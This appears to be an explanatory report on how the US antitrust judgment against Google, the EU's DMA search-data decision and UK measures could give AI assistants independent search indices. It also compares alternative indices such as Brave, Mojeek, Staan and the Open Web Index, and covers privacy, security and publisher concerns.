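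AI has probably reduced the cost of ranking more than the cost of coverage. An embedding model can match a question to a page that nobody has clicked on, and a language model can help judge relevance or identify spam, though AI also makes spam cheaper to produce. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, better embedding-based search raised GPT-5's accuracy on the same set of documents. But a model can't rank a recall notice that the crawler never found or wasn't allowed to read.

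The Commission argues that click data still gives Google's chatbots an advantage over ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Vibe in finding web content. It made this argument to justify its decision and did not derive it from an experiment that isolated the effect of click data.

### What Google must share in the United States

The US court's final judgment of December 2025 requires Google to provide three things to companies that qualify:

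| What Google must provide | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Index data | The address of every page in its web index, known duplicates, when Google first saw and last crawled each page, a spam score and a device label | The pages' text and Google's ranking signals |
| User data, at least twice | Search records behind two Google systems, GLUE and RankEmbed, that help rank results | The algorithms and trained language models |
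| Search results, for five years | Ranked web results, query corrections, and some local, map, image, video and Knowledge Panel content | The right to resell the results |

Google must supply the first two at marginal cost, the extra cost of supplying them. It can charge more for search results, but no more than it charges any other customer.

A company qualifies if it meets security standards, accepts audits, poses no risk to US national security and shows that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising. It must prove this again every year. AI companies can qualify if answering questions on a wide range of subjects is one of their product's main functions. The court expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to renew their status easily.

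Companies that receive Google's data can't sell or share it unless the court or its Technical Committee, a group that helps enforce the judgment, allows it. But they can sell their own search results, even if Google's data helped improve them. For example, a company could use Google's list of web addresses to find pages missing from its index, then crawl them and rank them in its own way. This could give AI assistants better independent suppliers of search results.

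When a competitor sells search results supplied by Google, buyers have another seller, but Google still ranks the results. The court intended this supply as a stopgap, so a competitor can use it for at most 40% of its US queries in the first year, and the limit falls over five years. But the competitor chooses which queries to send. Suppose it answers 80% of its US queries from its own index and sends the most obscure 20% to Google. It would use only half of its first-year allowance, yet depend entirely on Google for obscure questions, such as whether a regulator has recalled the fictional Calder 40 heater.

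The judgment also covers only queries from human users and excludes "synthetic queries", a limit that could matter even more to assistants. If the queries that assistants write for their users count as synthetic, AI companies will get little from this part of the judgment. That would be odd, because the court rejected strict display rules partly so that companies like OpenAI could present results in their own way.

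### The US appeals

Google appealed on January 16, 2026, and asked for a pause in data sharing, Berg (2026) reported in *Google Appeals DOJ Search Win, Seeks Data-Sharing Stay*. It also wanted to pause the supply of search results and adverts, arguing that supplying them would make it less able to detect fraud against its advertisers, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*.

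The judgment lasts six years, and most of it was due to take effect by mid-2026, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six-year search remedies*. The government has also appealed and wants to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports.

Both sides asked the appeals court for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not scheduled one by October 21, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), so there is no ruling yet.

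The two sides are also still arguing about how to carry out the judgment. In late October, Google told the trial court that enforcers' demands went beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. It is unclear whether any competitor has received data under the judgment.

### Search data in the European Union

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires Google to share data about searches, but not its index or live results. Google first offered this data in March 2024. Only one company took a licence, and it bought a small sample.

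Google's privacy filter made the data much less useful. It kept a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words within 13 months. This removed 90–100% of distinct queries, including almost all the rare ones that a small search engine most needs. Price was another obstacle. Companies with less than €50 million in relevant revenue paid about €1.6 million for each quarter's full dataset, or €6.4 million a year, which is at least 13% of that revenue.

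The Commission proposed new measures in April 2026 and adopted a binding decision on July 16. Google must start sharing the data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

Under the new rules, Google must check the parts of a query separately. It keeps the query if more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each word, name or other item in it, and if the query isn't unusually long. "Calder 40 overnight safety" could therefore be kept even if only one person had ever typed it. The Commission estimates that this test removes only 10–20% of distinct queries.

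A competitor would see which pages Google showed for the query, in what order, and which ones users clicked. If the recall notice was among those pages, the competitor could crawl it. But if Google had never shown the notice, it wouldn't appear in the data. A ranking trained on these records may also reproduce some of Google's preferences.

Companies whose AI chatbots search the web can apply for Google's data. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, an applicant must have provided search in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old with more than €50 million in investment. It also needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. Google can charge the cost of sharing the data plus a limited return, with a further margin in exceptional cases, such as for very large companies.

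Recipients can use the data to improve crawling, ranking and the searches behind a chatbot's answers. They can't train a general-purpose language model on it, pass it to anyone else or systematically copy Google's results. Each company can receive data for up to five years. The data must be at least seven days old, so a company that wants to find a recall announced yesterday will still need its own crawler. The April proposal would have required daily sharing.

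The decision covers searches in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the Commission has left the sharing of Gemini's data to further talks. Google appealed to the EU's General Court in September, according to *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026). An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the decision.

### Search histories in Britain

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google a special regulatory status in October 2025 because of its power in search. Schwartz reports that in June 2026 Google was ordered to let users transfer their search data to authorised companies, such as those offering rewards or personalised discounts.

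Each person must choose to transfer their own search history. If enough did, a search company could learn from the records, but it wouldn't get Google's index or a representative set of searches. The CMA has also proposed rules on fair ranking and on publishers' control over Google's use of their pages in AI answers. These rules could change what appears in Google's results, but they wouldn't give assistants a new index.

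The measures therefore differ in how much independence they could create:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What a competitor could build |
|---|---|---|
| US index data | Binding, under appeal | An independent ranking, if it crawls the pages itself |
| US user data | Binding, under appeal | A separate ranking that may resemble Google's |
| US search results | Binding, under appeal | A service that repackages Google's ranking |
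| EU search data | Binding, under appeal; access due in January 2027 | A separate ranking that may resemble Google's |
| UK data transfers | Binding | Little without an index of its own |

### Four alternatives

The Open Web Index comes from OpenWebSearch.eu, a group of European research institutions and computing centres that began work in 2022 and opened a pilot in 2025. The German search engine Ecosia and the French search engine Qwant announced a joint venture in 2024 to build a European index called Staan. Brave and Mojeek each built their own index.

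| Index | Coverage | Main languages | Openness | Funding | Use by assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Web Index | A limited part of the web | Many, with a European focus | Users can download index files | Initial EU grant of €8.5 million | No major assistant known |
| Qwant–Ecosia (Staan) | Built to answer a growing share of the two search engines' queries | French and German first | API | The two companies | Offered to AI developers; extent of use unclear |
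| Brave | 40 billion pages in 2026 | Many | Paid API | Brave's wider business and API sales | Most of the ten leading models, according to Brave |
| Mojeek | Several billion pages | Mostly English | Public search site and paid API | Private investors | No major assistant known |

Brave, Mojeek and Staan can all provide independent rankings because they crawl and order pages without copying Google or Bing. Staan is more limited as long as Qwant and Ecosia still need suppliers besides Staan for some searches, so an assistant that uses either search engine's full results may still get some of them from Bing or Google.

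The Open Web Index separates crawling from ranking. Ten developers could download the same files and rank them differently, so no one company would decide which page came first. But if the shared crawler missed the Calder 40 recall notice, all ten rankings would omit it. The project's initial grant was less than 0.05% of what Google thought Apple would need to spend, so the project can't be expected to match Google's coverage.

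Independence alone doesn't make an index useful. Mojeek's ranking doesn't depend on Google's, but an index with a few billion pages is less likely to contain a page about an obscure product recall than one with 40 billion. For a question in French, Staan might do better than a larger index that concentrates on English. Developers have to test each index on the questions their users ask.

### Privacy and security

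Google's strongest objection to sharing user data is that searches can reveal illnesses, debts and other secrets. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search logs with users' names replaced by numbers. Each number linked one person's searches, so people could identify some users by combining clues about health, surnames and neighbourhoods.

The EU measures are meant to prevent this by removing account details and linking no more than three related queries from the same person. Each query must also come from a group of at least 1,000 people who searched that day in the same language, on the same type of device and in the same area. If the group is too small, Google widens the area to the whole country, and it drops the query if the group is still too small.

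Google says its staff identified several people in less than two hours when they tested the April proposal. The Commission replies that the staff chose the worst cases and never showed that an attacker could identify randomly chosen users with high probability. The Commission also later made the groups larger.

Some risk remained in the Commission's own tests. When two experts tried to work out which queries came from the same person, their success rate was as low as 10% for queries on similar subjects in a group of 1,000. For very similar queries, it was about 50% even in a group of 5,000. Linking two searches about the same heater reveals little, whereas the AOL logs linked searches about unrelated parts of a person's life. The Commission relies on contracts and yearly audits to reduce the remaining risk, although an audit can't undo a leak.

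The number of people who objected to the measures is weak evidence of how serious the risk is, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part in the Commission's consultation.

In the US case, Google (2025) argued that letting competitors sell or share its data would violate users' privacy. The judge largely agreed and barred competitors from doing either without special permission. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had earlier defended the government's proposal, arguing that its privacy protections were consistent with those the agency commonly imposes on companies.

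Sharing also gives hackers more places to attack. Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, warns that searches will be at risk once they leave the company's data centres. The EU requires recipients to encrypt the data and keep it separate from their other systems. An independent auditor must also check their safeguards before they receive the main dataset. These rules should reduce the risk, though each new recipient still adds some.

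The US index data carries a different risk because it includes Google's spam scores. A spammer who obtained them could learn which of their sites had escaped detection. Restricting the scores to approved competitors reduces the risk, but a leak could still weaken Google's spam filter and those of any competitors that had copied its scores.

### The incentive to build an index

Google argues that competitors will copy its results and profit from its investment. Neither the US nor the EU measures require Google to hand over its algorithms, and the EU bans systematic copying. The Commission also points out that Google will keep more detailed data than it shares, so it will still have reason to improve its search engine.

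The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) support the EU's approach as a way to overcome Google's scale advantage. But the data helps a competitor build an index only if the competitor also pays for crawling and maintenance. Fox objects that most recipients of the data won't be European. That may matter for industrial policy, but an American company with its own crawler and ranking would still give European users another source of results.

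Cheap search results are more likely than shared data to discourage investment. An assistant's developer has less reason to spend years building an index if it can buy Google's results cheaply, and suppliers such as Brave could lose customers. For this reason, the US judge refused to make Google sell results at marginal cost. The falling limit is another safeguard, but it won't produce a new index if competitors switch to Bing when their access ends.

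Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work Even if Company Stays on Top*, argues that the US measures can succeed without ending Google's lead. They can also make assistants more accurate without ending it. A new index that handled 2% of searches could prevent a serious error if it contained a recall notice that Google lacked and developers used it for safety questions. Ten new search engines that repackaged Google's results would not prevent that error, because they would lack the notice too.

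### What publishers stand to lose

More indices mean more crawlers, and each crawler uses a website's bandwidth. Publishers may also object if a new index is used for AI answers that replace visits to their sites. The US judgment gives competitors page addresses rather than copies of the pages, and it doesn't transfer publishers' intellectual property rights. A publisher can still block a competitor's crawler or ask for payment.

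That protection also limits what the judgment can achieve. A competitor might learn from Google that a local newspaper reported on a fire caused by a Calder 40, but be unable to read the article. Licensing could solve the problem for large publishers, but negotiating with millions of small sites would be impractical.

A shared crawler like the Open Web Index's would put less strain on websites, because one visit could serve many search engines. But each publisher's choice about whether to block it would matter more, because a newspaper that did so would disappear from every service that relied on the index's files.
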